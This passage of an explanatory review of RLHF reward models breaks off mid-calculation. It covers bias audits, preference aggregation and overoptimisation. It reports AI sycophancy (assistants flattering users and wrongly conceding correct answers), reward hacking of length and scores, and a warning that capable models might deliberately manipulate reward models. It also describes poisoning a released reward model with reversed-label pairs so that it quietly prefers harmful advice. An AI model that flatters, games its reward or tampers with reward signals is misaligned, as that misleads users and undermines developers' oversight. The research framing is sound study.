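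To compare these scores with human judgements, the researchers used EloEverything, a website where visitors see two subjects from Wikipedia and pick the one they rank higher. About 12,500 people had made 1.8 million choices among roughly 7,500 subjects. Their choices put "Black people" around 203rd, while the ten reward models ranked the same phrase 6,591st on average, close to the bottom. "Human sexual activity" was 45th in the human ranking and 5,913th in the models' ranking.

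When the researchers searched for the short answers that the reward model scored lowest, the word "Jews" turned up both for a question asking for the greatest thing ever and for "What, in one word, is the worst thing ever?" This looks more like avoidance of the word in any context than hostility towards the group. A reward model that had learned hostility should give the name a high score as an answer to the second question.

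Christian and colleagues suggest that harmlessness training is responsible. If words for minority groups appear mostly in hateful responses that raters rejected, a reward model can learn to penalise the words themselves. The higher counts of "Muslim" and "Jewish" in Anthropic's red-teaming data, mentioned earlier, fit this explanation. But Christian and colleagues didn't compare reward models trained with and without such data, so their explanation remains a guess. If they are right, training meant to prevent abuse of minority groups could make a model less likely to mention them at all.

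The reward models were also better at ordering good answers than bad ones. The correlation between human and model rankings was 0.19 for the 100 subjects people ranked highest and 0.08 for the 100 they ranked lowest. Most models placed "The Holocaust", which people ranked last, well above the bottom. The researchers think this may be partly because raters are asked which response is better, and never which is worse. This weakness matters for preventing harm, which requires distinguishing bad answers from very bad ones.

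All these results come from answers of one or a few words, which an assistant would rarely give. A reward model might score the same word quite differently in a full sentence. The website's visitors are also not a representative sample, and they saw pictures and answered a slightly different question.

### What the base model leaves behind

The ten reward models differed more than one might expect, given their shared purpose. One of the Gemma-based models ranked "love" first, while a Llama-based model from the same developer ranked "freedom" first. Christian and colleagues traced this difference to the base models in a 2026 follow-up.

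Psychologists have sorted a list of words into two groups. Agency words, such as "success" and "skills", concern individual achievement, and communion words, such as "friends" and "love", concern relationships. Across 27 versions of the question about the greatest thing, Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. On average, the Gemma-based models' ten highest-ranked answers included five communion words and no agency words, while the Llama-based models' top ten included 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words.

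The underlying language models showed the same difference in the probabilities they assigned to these words before any training on instructions or preferences. This suggests the reward models inherited it, but public reward models differ in many ways besides their base model. The researchers therefore trained their own reward models from a Llama model and a Gemma model of similar size. They used the same comparisons and settings for both, so only the base model could explain any remaining difference.

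With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two narrowed during the first third of training and then stayed roughly constant. In separate runs with 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons from another source, more data made the final gap smaller, and largely closing it took about 100,000 or more.

Even that amount doesn't always help. Reward models built on Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, leaned even further towards communion than Gemma's, and 100,000 comparisons didn't close their gap with either of the others. Two public reward models trained on more than 630,000 comparisons still differed strikingly. Their developers used a method designed to preserve the base model's ability to write text, and it may have preserved the base model's values too.

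A developer might reasonably want either leaning, but the problem is that nobody chose them. The raters' comparisons were supposed to determine what the reward model scores highly, but where they provide little evidence, the base model's tendencies determine the scores instead. The experiments used small models, with 2 to 3 billion parameters, and measured preferences between single words. They didn't include training a language model on the scores.

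### A thousand harmful comparisons

A reward model's preferences can also change a great deal after release. In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (October 2026), Puri and Prakash trained each of two leading Skywork reward models a little further on 1,000 comparisons with the labels reversed. One of the models had come first in Malik and colleagues' ranking. Both responses in every pair sounded sensible, but the harmful one was labelled as preferred. In one example, a parent describes a two-year-old's first seizure during a fever. The response labelled as preferred says there is usually no need to rush to hospital, while the rejected one tells the parent to have the child seen that day.

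All 1,000 pairs came from one field, either medicine or finance. The researchers then tested the reward models on 799 new pairs from eight fields, written by a different language model so that a familiar style couldn't explain the results. Before the extra training, the Llama-based reward model never preferred the harmful response. After training on medical pairs, it preferred the harmful response in 86% of pairs from the seven other fields, including law, careers and home safety. After training on financial pairs, it did so in 97%.

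Any narrow training might cause some of this change, so the researchers also trained a control model on 1,000 medical pairs in which both responses were sound and the more polite one was labeled as preferred. That model preferred harmful advice in 9.5% of pairs. The harmful labels therefore caused most of the change, though training on a harmless preference also caused some.

The control also helps explain how so few examples could have such a broad effect. A reward model gives a response a higher score when there is a smaller angle between its internal summary of the response and the direction set by the weights of its scoring layer. In the original model, the average angle was 78° for sound advice and 93° for harmful advice, a difference of about 15°. Training on politeness narrowed the difference to about 1°, with sound advice still ahead. Training on harmful pairs also narrowed it, but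 left harmful advice ahead by about 1°. Narrow training had brought good and bad advice so close together that a tiny further shift reversed their order. The researchers haven't shown that this narrowing is necessary for the reversal.

RewardBench 2 would hardly have revealed the problem. The corrupted Llama-based models lost only about 5 points overall and still scored higher than the other reward model did before any tampering. On the safety section, the model trained on medical pairs fell from 96% to 85%, which suggests a slightly weaker model rather than one whose preferences have reversed. The benchmark counts only which response scores higher, so its results also didn't show how much the gaps between scores had shrunk. Sound advice had scored an average of 37 points higher than harmful advice, but in the corrupted models harmful advice scored about 3 points higher.

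The safety result also shows that the models had learned to prefer dangerous advice that sounds reasonable, not harmful responses in general. On open-ended questions, such as what to do when bored, they preferred the harmful response 17% of the time after the medical training and 37% after the financial training.

The experiment realistically models someone tampering with a reward model and putting it online for others to download. It is less informative about ordinary errors by raters. The original models had learned from 26 million curated pairs, and the 1,000 harmful pairs came afterward, with nothing to balance them. The same number of mistakes scattered among the 26 million would probably have had little effect.

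### Do these biases reach the trained model?

None of these five audits included training a language model on the scores, so they don't show how the biases would affect one. A bias in the reward model might not matter if the policy never writes the affected responses, or if the KL penalty keeps the policy from shifting toward them. The bias might also grow during training.

Demir and colleagues' experiment with Skywork, described in the previous section, comes closest to following a bias all the way through training. Before training, they checked how the reward model scored the same response when only the person in the prompt changed. It gave higher scores when the prompt described a white person or a man. The difference was larger for responses the language model had written for such a prompt.

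Only part of this bias can affect training with GRPO. Suppose a prompt that describes a man adds 0.5 to the score of every response. GRPO subtracts the average score for the prompt, so the 0.5 cancels out. But suppose the prompt adds 0.7 to the kind of response the model tends to write for men, and 0.5 to the kind it tends to write for women. The first kind then gains 0.2 over the second. Training will make it more common when the prompt describes a man, and men and women will get increasingly different answers.

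After training, the language model treated the groups less equally, as this reasoning predicts. But the researchers didn't train a second language model using a reward model without this bias, so they can't say how much of the change the bias caused.

Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, showed more directly that a bias in preference data can pass through the reward model into the trained policy and become stronger there. *RM-Bench* (2024) reports that reward models that are better at putting substance before style are associated with policies less biased towards style. This is only a correlation, and it doesn't cover stereotypes or dialect. Puri and Prakash think the harm from the corrupted reward models would plausibly spread to a policy, but they describe this risk as inferred, not demonstrated.

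### Does a high benchmark score predict a good trained model?

Developers mostly choose a reward model for its general quality, so they need to know whether benchmark accuracy predicts the result of using it. Malik and colleagues tested this for both common uses.

In one experiment, a language model wrote 16 answers to each question in a set of tests, including mathematics, programming and factual knowledge. Each of 113 reward models then picked the answer it scored highest. Reward models that did better on RewardBench 2 tended to pick better answers, with a correlation of 0.87. The correlation is strong, but the two tasks are very similar, because RewardBench 2 also tests whether a reward model can pick the best of a few responses.

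The benchmark predicted the results of reinforcement learning less well. The researchers trained the same language model with PPO using 17 different reward models. The language model averaged 54.1 on their tests before this training, and training it with DPO on similar comparisons instead gave 60.3. Very weak reward models produced worse results, as the benchmark predicted. But reward models with benchmark scores anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 all led to about the same result as DPO, so a higher score within that range made no practical difference.

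Some reward models with top scores did badly because they didn't suit the language model being trained. Results dropped sharply when the two came from different lines of models, even though both descended from the same Llama base. Results also dropped when the reward model had learned from different kinds of prompts than those used to train the language model. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply a successful reward model's training recipe to their own model instead of downloading the top scorer. However, a reward model from the same family will share some of the language model's inherited values, so it may be less likely to correct them.

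Accuracy also doesn't measure the size of the gaps between scores. Malik and colleagues cite *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) for the finding that the spread of scores across a policy's responses matters too. In the earlier example of the angry spreadsheet user, training with β = 1 raised the share of calm help from 30% to 71%. If every score were a hundredth as large, the order of the replies and the reward model's accuracy would stay the same, but the share would rise only to 30.4%. A developer who notices the problem can compensate by lowering β or rescaling the scores.

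Researchers disagree about how useful accuracy is. In a synthetic setting, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, found only a weak link between a reward model's accuracy and the quality of the policy trained on it. Reward models with similar accuracy could produce quite different policies, and how well accuracy predicted the outcome depended a lot on how accuracy was measured. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), however, reports a correlation of 0.77 between benchmark results and real people's preferences among the trained models, with accuracy among the best predictors.

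That study also suggests that a reward model's weakest results may predict the outcome better than its average does, so it is worth looking at results by category, especially for abuse and bias. Ghazaryan and Dönmez divided their safety test into five kinds of risk. Four of the five leading reward models did worst on discrimination, with accuracy between 76% and 86%. The same four scored between 90% and 96% on hazardous information.

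## Whose judgement does the score represent?

Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI wrote that their procedure aligned InstructGPT to the preferences of "a specific group of people (mostly our labelers and researchers)". They did not claim that the model had learned human values.

"Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback" describes several influences on the preferences used to train its models. The raters were mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia. The researchers wrote the raters' instructions and settled difficult cases in a shared chat room, so the raters' choices also reflected the researchers' preferences. Customers supplied most of the prompts, and what a customer wants may not be good for the people who use its product. For most of the project, OpenAI picked its customers from a waiting list that had started with its own employees.

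To save money, OpenAI had only one rater judge most comparisons, so the data rarely showed whether other people would have disagreed. Ouyang and colleagues write that nobody could train a system that matches everyone's preferences at once.

### Comparing reward models with opinion surveys

In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle measured whose opinions seven publicly available reward models match most closely. The main test used 493 questions from American opinion surveys, with answers from people in 60 demographic groups. One question is how likely robots or computers are to do the respondent's type of work within 30 years. The reward model scores each possible answer, from "definitely happen" to "definitely not happen". A formula then converts the scores into shares that add up to 100%, with larger shares for higher scores.

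Elle compared these shares with the share of people in each group who gave each answer. The measure is 1 if the two match exactly and 0 if they are as far apart as possible. It accounts for the order of the answers, so confusing "definitely" with "probably" lowers it less than confusing "definitely" with "definitely not".

How well a reward model matched people overall depended mostly on the model. On a second dataset, with people from many countries, the overall match ranged from 0.73 to 0.93 across models. But the groups that one model matched better were largely the same for the others. When the American groups were ranked by how well each model matched them, the average rank correlation between models was 0.67. The models best matched people from the American South and people with less formal education. They matched some religious groups and people with very liberal or very conservative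 views less well.

Part of this pattern may come from the conversion formula. If a reward model's scores are close together, the formula gives every answer a similar share, which resembles the answers of a group with mixed opinions more than those of a group that mostly agrees. That could make strongly ideological groups look badly represented even if the reward model had no political leaning. Still, the consistent ranking suggests that switching reward models wouldn't necessarily help the lowest-ranked groups.

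Elle then tried to move the scores towards particular groups by adding text to the prompt. One version described the person answering, another told the model to answer as a member of the group, and a third included a survey question that revealed the group. The effects were small, and most reward models matched a group better without the added text. On a test of stereotypes, the added text made two models more likely to reward stereotyped sentences and one less likely. The approach probably failed because the training comparisons didn't record who was judging, so the network had little chance to learn how preferences vary between groups.

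The seven models are fairly old, since Elle collected most of the results in 2024. The study also did not train a language model on the models' scores.

### What one score does to disagreement

Suppose raters compare two replies to the angry spreadsheet user. Both fix the formula, but one adds a joke about people of a certain age and computers. Of the raters, 70% mildly prefer the reply with the joke, and the other 30% find the joke deeply hurtful. If everyone picks the reply they prefer, the Bradley–Terry model fits this gap:

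score with joke − score without joke = ln(0.7 / 0.3) = 0.85

The gap would also be 0.85 if the 30% merely found the joke a bit stale. Suppose the joke is worth +1 to each person who likes it. If it is worth −1 to each of the others, its average value is +0.4. If it is worth −10 to them, the comparisons are the same, but the average is −2.3, and most people would say the assistant shouldn't tell it.

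As with the two physicists, reinforcement learning can then turn a modest lead in score into giving the same reply almost every time. If the policy starts out equally likely to give either reply, training with β = 0.25 would make it tell the joke 97% of the time, including to the people it hurts.

Real raters are less consistent, and how often they pick a reply partly reflects how strongly they feel. People who barely prefer the joke might pick it only 60% of the time, while those it hurts almost never do. The joke then wins about 42% of comparisons and the gap becomes −0.32, so the reward model scores the reply without the joke slightly higher. But once people reject a reply every time, their choices can't show any stronger dislike.

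### Hidden context and the Borda count

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the rater's identity. The paper gives the example of a chatbot for college applicants that learns from its customers, most of whom come from high-income families. These customers would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. Most users benefit slightly, but some students may never find out how to pay for college.

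The researchers prove that, with unlimited data and every pair of responses equally common, a standard reward model ranks responses by their Borda count. A response's Borda count is its average probability of winning against the alternatives, and it corresponds to a well-known voting rule.

The Borda count can differ from majority rule. Suppose the example had a third reply, with a broken formula, and 60% of raters ranked the joke first, the plain fix second and the broken formula last. The other 40% put the plain fix first. The table shows the average share of comparisons that each reply wins against the other two, depending on where the 40% rank the joke.

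| Reply | The 40% rank the joke second | The 40% rank the joke last |
|---|---|---|
| Joke | 80% | 60% |
| Plain fix | 70% | 70% |
| Broken formula | 0% | 20% |

In both cases 60% of raters prefer the joke to the plain fix, but in the second case the plain fix scores higher because comparisons with a bad third reply showed how much the minority dislikes the joke. Without that reply, the joke would have scored higher. The result therefore depends partly on which responses raters happened to see.

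Raters can also exploit this. If the 40% actually prefer the joke to a broken formula, they can claim otherwise and make the plain fix win. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that this gives raters an incentive to misreport their preferences. According to *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026), Kleine Buening and colleagues have proposed a training method that largely removes this incentive by using a median of estimated rewards.

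Pooling people's choices produces scores that rank responses by their average value to people if disagreements follow the same random pattern for every response. This condition fails when some responses divide people far more than others do, as a joke about a group probably would. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover the order of average values from comparisons alone. They caution that giving full weight to strong feelings could be dangerous too, because the people with the most extreme preferences would have the most influence.

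*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) reports a result more favourable to RLHF, a 2025 proof by Xiao and colleagues that it respects majority preferences between pairs if a single person judges each comparison. OpenAI collected most of its data this way. But one person's choice is weak evidence of what most people would choose, so the result doesn't show that the scores represent the public.

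### How far the result can fall short

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measured how much average value people can lose when training uses only their choices. Each person values each response between 0 and 1, and picks between two responses by a personal Bradley–Terry formula:

P(picks A over B) = σ(k × (value of A − value of B))

A larger k means more reliable choices. With k = 5, someone who values one response at 1 and the other at 0 picks the better one 99.3% of the time. The researchers define distortion as the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average value to the average value that the trained policy delivers, so a distortion of 1 would be perfect.

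If each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below:

(k / 2) × (1 + e^(−k)) / (1 − e^(−k))

For k = 5 this is about 2.5, even with unlimited raters. An example based on their proof shows why. Suppose 20% of people value one response at 1 and all the others at 0, while the other 80% value that response at 0 and all the others at 0.1. The special response has an average value of 0.20, compared with 0.08 for each of the others. But it wins only about half of its comparisons, because the minority almost always picks it and the majority picks against it 62% of the time. Comparisons between any two of the other responses also split evenly. An algorithm therefore can't identify the special response from the comparisons, and if there are many responses it will probably pick one worth 0.08.

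RLHF can do worse than this limit. Without a KL penalty, its distortion grows at least in proportion to k, about twice as fast as the limit for large k. When the policy must stay close to its starting point, the distortion can grow exponentially. In that case, the reward model may fit the most common comparisons well but get a rare pair wrong, and the policy may be mostly limited to choosing between the two responses in that pair.

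Nash learning from human feedback looks for a policy whose responses would not lose on average to those of any other allowed policy in head-to-head comparisons. Because it doesn't give each response a score, it avoids forcing everyone's choices onto one scale, but it can't recover information missing from those choices.

All these figures describe worst cases in a simplified setting with a single prompt. They prove that training on comparisons can serve people badly on average, but not that existing assistants do.

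### Preferences and values

The theory so far assumes that satisfying people's preferences is the right aim, but some philosophers and AI researchers reject this. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, which comparisons leave out. If kindness and honesty conflict, a rater may have no fixed way to weigh one against the other, yet still has to pick a reply. The reward model then gives each reply a single score, as if people could always trade one value for the other.

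People also choose things they don't endorse. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) objects that preference-based methods treat addiction as an authentic preference and can't represent shared norms. An assistant that flatters a lonely user may win every comparison with one that encourages the user to call a friend. Some preferences, such as enjoying the humiliation of others, arguably shouldn't count at all. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that the standard theory of rational choice doesn't specify which preferences are acceptable. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) adds that current methods treat preferences as uniform and unchanging.

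One reply to the charge of confusing preferences with values is that developers needn't claim to have captured values. Ouyang and colleagues said they were aligning their model to what users appeared to intend, and that their raters, researchers and customers were not necessarily the right source of preferences. This answers the charge, but it leaves open what an assistant used by the public should aim for.

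Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, offers the material for a better reply by distinguishing three roles that raters can have:

- As an extension of the designers, they judge responses as the company would, and the company may overrule them.
- As a source of evidence, they help to establish a fact, such as whether a claim is true or whether a community finds a word offensive.
- As an authority, they decide how the system should behave because they represent the public, even if the designers disagree.

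A rater in the first role applies a standard rather than a personal preference. If the question is which reply better follows a rule against insults, the rater judges how well each reply meets that rule, and the rule can express a value. The objection therefore applies mainly to raters who pick what they like. For the others, the important questions are who wrote the standard and whether the raters understood it.

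Raters often may not know whose standards to apply. Coyne points out that OpenAI's request for "helpful, truthful, and harmless" outputs didn't make clear whether raters should apply company policy, their own views or their community's. If different raters applied different standards, their disagreements would partly reflect how they read the instructions.

OpenAI selected InstructGPT's raters partly for agreement with its researchers, which makes sense if the raters are meant to extend the researchers' judgement. A company that chose raters this way and then presented them as representing the public would be shifting responsibility for its own decisions onto them.

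Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose aligning a system with standards suited to its social role, such as those of a good assistant, and having everyone affected negotiate them. This suits the problem of abuse, since people expect a receptionist to stay civil whether or not a caller enjoys insults. But someone still has to judge whether a reply meets the standard, and human comparisons are one way to do that. The more ambitious alternatives aren't ready to replace these comparisons. *Full-Stack Alignment* proposes representing values and norms in richer detail, but describes this approach as still mostly theoretical.

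### Wider pools, separate scores and public input

The simplest remedy is to ask more kinds of people. PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on language models, covers 1,500 people from 75 countries. It records details such as their age, education and religion, so researchers can see which groups disagree. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites work by Ali and colleagues showing that the demographic make-up of the raters can change how the trained model behaves.

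But a representative pool doesn't protect a small group. If a joke hurts 3% of the population and everyone else mildly prefers it, a representative sample gives it a lead of ln(0.97 / 0.03) = 3.5 points, far more than in the earlier example. Coyne therefore distinguishes representation, which means matching the proportions in the population, from diversity, which means including people who can recognise different harms.

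Once developers know who the raters were, they can give some of them more weight. Ouyang and colleagues suggested doing this for text that disproportionately affects a minority. In the first joke example, counting each of the hurt raters 2.33 times would bring the gap to zero, and counting them three times would favour leaving the joke out by 0.25. The comparisons don't determine the right weight, so someone has to choose it. Gordon and colleagues' "jury learning", which Coyne discusses, makes this choice explicit by modelling each rater separately and letting the developer choose which groups decide, and in what proportions.

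A reward model can also estimate how much people disagree. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained models to predict a range of scores for each response instead of a single score. They tested this on Anthropic's data without telling the models whether a worker had been judging helpfulness or harm. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful response higher for 25% of prompts designed to get around safety training. Using the low end of each predicted range reduced this to 13%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68% to 66%. A divisive joke might also get a low score this way, but the experiment tested disagreement between two sets of instructions, not between groups of people. Because the method learns only from comparisons, it also can't reliably recover how strongly people feel.

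Other researchers train a separate reward model for each group. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) describes a proof that a single reward model can't serve diverse groups equitably. The remedy proposed alongside the proof estimates a reward for each group, then makes the result for the worst-served group as good as possible. This would stop a majority from outvoting everyone else, but it requires comparing scores between groups. If everyone in one group mildly likes a joke and everyone in another strongly dislikes it, both groups choose consistently, so their scores can look equally strong. The rule may also let a very small group block a response that nearly everyone else values.

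The case for going further and giving each user their own reward model is strongest for matters of taste. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) points out that one person can be in the minority on formality, level of detail and communication style at once. Suppose 30% of users disagree with the majority on each of these, and the three tastes are unrelated. Then about 66% of users are in the minority on at least one, so a model that always follows the majority fully suits only about a third of its users.

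Few users provide enough comparisons to train their own reward model, so *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) trains one policy that takes a user's group memberships into account. Training one policy per group would not work because the groups can overlap. Ten groups can produce up to 1,024 combinations, so training a policy for each combination would split the data too finely.

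They tested the method on people's ratings of four coffees, training on one simulated comparison per person. The worst-served group got about 93% of the value it would have got from the best fixed mix of coffees for its members (an average distortion of 1.08), compared with about 78% under Nash learning without groups (1.28). The gain depends on the members of each group having similar tastes. Coffee is also an easy case, because one person's choice doesn't offend anyone else.

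The public can also help write the guidelines. Coyne describes Collective Constitutional AI, in which an outside body, for example one chosen to be representative, selects the principles that a language model then applies. People who would disagree about a particular joke may still agree on a rule about jokes that target a group. They can also debate a rule openly, which they can't do with thousands of separate clicks. But a language model still interprets the rule, so the public might approve of the wording and still disagree with some of the scores.

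The evidence for most of these remedies consists of proofs and small experiments. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) says some links between the newer training methods and voting theory are not yet settled practice.

### One standard on abuse, or several?

The best argument for a common standard on abuse is that the victim often isn't the user. Someone who asks for a cruel message about a colleague may be delighted with it, and a reward model fitted to that user would give it a high score without taking the colleague's preferences into account. Ouyang and colleagues similarly noted that models tailored to particular groups could still affect the rest of society.

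A common standard is also easier to publish and test, and it can be applied without knowing or guessing a user's religion, race or politics. Guessing risks stereotyping. In the experiment by Demir and colleagues described earlier, a reward model gave higher scores to answers tailored to race or gender, which probably contributed to less equal treatment.

One argument for having several standards is that someone has to set a common one, and their judgement may not suit everyone it applies to. Words that outsiders take for abuse can be ordinary or affectionate within a community, and reward models score some dialects less accurately. A rule written by the majority may therefore suppress the speech of the people it was meant to protect, while missing insults that only they recognise. Reasonable people also disagree about how blunt, irreverent or political an assistant should be. If one company's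 standard applies to hundreds of millions of users, those who disagree have few ways to object.

These arguments mostly concern different decisions. Third parties need protection whatever the user prefers, which supports a shared minimum covering threats, harassment and the demeaning of groups. Tone, humour and bluntness towards a user who has asked for them can vary much more safely. Coyne's main recommendation, to separate the dimensions that raters judge and treat each separately, would allow this. Developers could apply a common rule score for abuse as a limit that no user's preference for abuse can outweigh, and use a personal or group score for style.

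People would still disagree about where to set the minimum. A model can reasonably tell the joke from the earlier example to a user who asks to be teased about age. If the same user wants to put the joke in an email to an older colleague, the shared rule should apply, and people from the group the joke targets should have a say in what that rule forbids.

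## What goes wrong when a model is trained hard against the score?

Even if a developer chooses suitable raters, the reward model only approximates their judgement. Reinforcement learning rewards the language model for exploiting the reward model's errors as well as for giving better responses. At first, higher scores usually mean better responses, but past some point the score keeps rising while quality levels off or falls. Researchers call this overoptimisation. It is a case of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

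### How training finds the reward model's errors

A reward model is most accurate on responses like those the raters compared. The language model still writes such responses early in training, but each update moves it towards whatever scores well. A response can score well because it is good or because the reward model overrates it, and the training algorithm can't distinguish the two cases because it uses only the score.

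*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) distinguishes several ways that training against a score can go wrong. The mildest is random error. Suppose a score is the true quality plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with equal variance. A response that scores 4 points above average is then expected to be only 2 points better than average, because half of its lead is expected to be noise. Higher-scoring responses are still better on average.

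Quality can fall only if the relationship between score and quality changes as training changes the policy. Gao and colleagues give length as an example. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may learn that longer is better without limit. The policy then writes answers far longer than any in the comparisons, and the score keeps rising even though the extra length no longer helps.

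### Checking one reward model with another

Bai and colleagues looked for this effect in 2022 by splitting their comparisons into two halves and training a reward model on each. They then trained a policy against the first reward model and scored its responses with both. If the policy was exploiting accidents of the first half of the data, the second reward model should give its responses lower scores than the first.

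Bai and colleagues found that the two scores stayed close for about 150,000 training samples. After that, the reward model used in training gave the higher average score, and the gap grew. They repeated the test with reward models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, and the larger ones were more robust.

This test misses any error that both halves of the data contain. For instance, both reward models could have learned to reward the broken web addresses that Anthropic's workers often overlooked. Asking people to compare versions of the policy from different points in training is a more direct check. Bai and colleagues did this too, and found that the policy improved considerably, but not by the amount the reward model predicted.

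### Measuring the decline with a "gold" model

Following the decline in detail would take a huge number of human judgements, so Gao and colleagues replaced the raters with a reward model. They used the 6-billion-parameter one from the InstructGPT project as the "gold" model, treating its scores as the truth. They had it label 100,000 pairs of responses and trained smaller "proxy" reward models on those labels. They then optimised a policy against a proxy and measured the real result with the gold model.

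The gold score rose and then fell. Two formulas describe the curve, where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy:

best-of-n: gold score = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (a − b × log d)

The number *a* sets how fast quality rises at first, and *b* sets how strongly the reward model's errors reduce it. Both depend on the reward model and the method. Bai and colleagues suggest that the square root appears because, when a policy changes by a small amount, the reward changes in proportion to that amount, but the KL divergence changes in proportion to its square.

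With the invented values a = 1 and b = 0.25 for best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = 2, with a gain of 1. That is a KL divergence of 4, or the best of about 150 responses. At d = 3, which takes about 22,000 responses, the gain is only 0.75, so the user would get a worse answer from a search almost 150 times as large. With a perfect reward model, a larger search could never make the answer worse.

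Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using searches of up to 1,000 responses, and it correctly predicted the results of searches of up to 60,000. In reinforcement learning, both the rise and the fall take far more KL divergence than in best-of-n, so KL divergence is a poor way to compare how strongly different methods have optimized against the score.

Larger reward models had a smaller b, so quality peaked later and higher. More comparisons also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 did little better than chance. Quadrupling the number of comparisons improved the gold score substantially, whereas training four times on the same comparisons made no difference.

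Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence, so the larger one did not seem to exploit the reward model faster. It gained less because it started from a better position. The researchers compared only these two sizes, and they warn that a much more capable model might deliberately manipulate the reward model, in which case the formulas could fail.

The gold model also can't reveal human raters' errors. If people choose a response that only looks right, a reward model trained on their choices learns to score it highly. The experiment measures how badly a proxy copies the gold model, so it misses any gap between the gold model and what people want.

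### What later work has added

Gao and colleagues found no neat formula for the effect of the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence allowed, the best achievable gain grows roughly in proportion to:

√(the smaller of log M and K)

The reasoning is similar to that for picking the best of many random draws. The best of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 10,000 is 3.9. The expected maximum grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of draws. A KL divergence of K allows a choice among about e^K responses. But M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, so they aren't enough to identify the best of a much larger number.

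This gives developers a rule for how far to train. The allowed KL divergence should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so ten times as much data justifies only about 2.3 more nats. Training less wastes information in the comparisons, and training more risks exploiting the reward model's errors.

Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The formula fitted closely, and far better than growth in proportion to M or its square root. For the smallest proxy, however, log M without the square root fitted about equally well. The researchers selected or reweighted existing responses rather than training a policy, and they leave tests with human preferences to future work.

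The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that overoptimisation also occurs in methods without a separate reward model, such as DPO, sometimes before the first pass through the data is finished.

### Length and hedging

The easiest error for a language model to exploit is the reward model's preference for longer responses. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal et al., 2023) found that longer responses accounted for most of the increase in reward in three settings. Replacing the reward model with a reward for length alone reproduced most of RLHF's improvement over training on demonstrations. This suggests that the tests of quality also favoured length, or that models often include more useful content when they write more.

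The preference for longer responses persists. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), standard GRPO training doubled the average response length of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on a chat benchmark, from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. Length grew throughout training.

InstructGPT sometimes hedged on simple questions. When someone asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there was "no way to accurately predict" the outcome, listed unknowns such as the cannonball's density and its distance from the pumpkin, and only at the end mentioned that the pumpkin might break. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that this came partly from their instructions, which sensibly told raters to reward epistemic humility (honesty about the limits of one's knowledge). Raters tended to favour cautious responses, and the reward model learned to favour caution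 even where the answer is obvious.

### Flattering falsehoods

Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear, even when that makes the answer less accurate or the advice worse. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found it in all five assistants they tested, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The assistants praised an argument more when the user claimed to like it. When a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" to correct answers, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. When a user suggested a wrong answer, even tentatively, one model's accuracy fell by up to 27%.

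To see whether raters had encouraged this, the researchers had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs of responses from Anthropic's helpfulness data using 23 features, such as whether a response was truthful or assertive. They then estimated how much each feature affected raters' choices. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which response raters preferred, but no single feature changed a response's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. Raters also favoured truthful responses.

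Sharma and colleagues tested the reward model behind Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions. It preferred a persuasive response that agreed with the misconception to a correction without an explanation 95% of the time. When the correction included an explanation, the reward model usually preferred the correction, but on the hardest misconceptions it still chose the sycophantic response 45% of the time. Human raters without internet access also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder. The researchers made the test deliberately tough by picking each sycophantic response as the best of 4,096 candidates.

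Using this reward model to pick the best of up to 32 responses made the language model less likely to repeat users' mistakes, but using it in the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2 had the opposite effect. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, so the reward model can't have caused all of it.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) explains that training increases sycophancy when agreement with a user's false belief is overrepresented among the highest-scoring responses. Whether it is overrepresented can depend on how hard the developer trains the model against the score.

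Suppose half of a policy's responses correct the user and half agree. All the corrections score 1. Nine in ten of the agreeing responses score 0, but the tenth is so charming that it scores 4. Corrections have the higher average, 1 against 0.4. By the exact solution given earlier, this is how often the trained policy agrees with the false belief:

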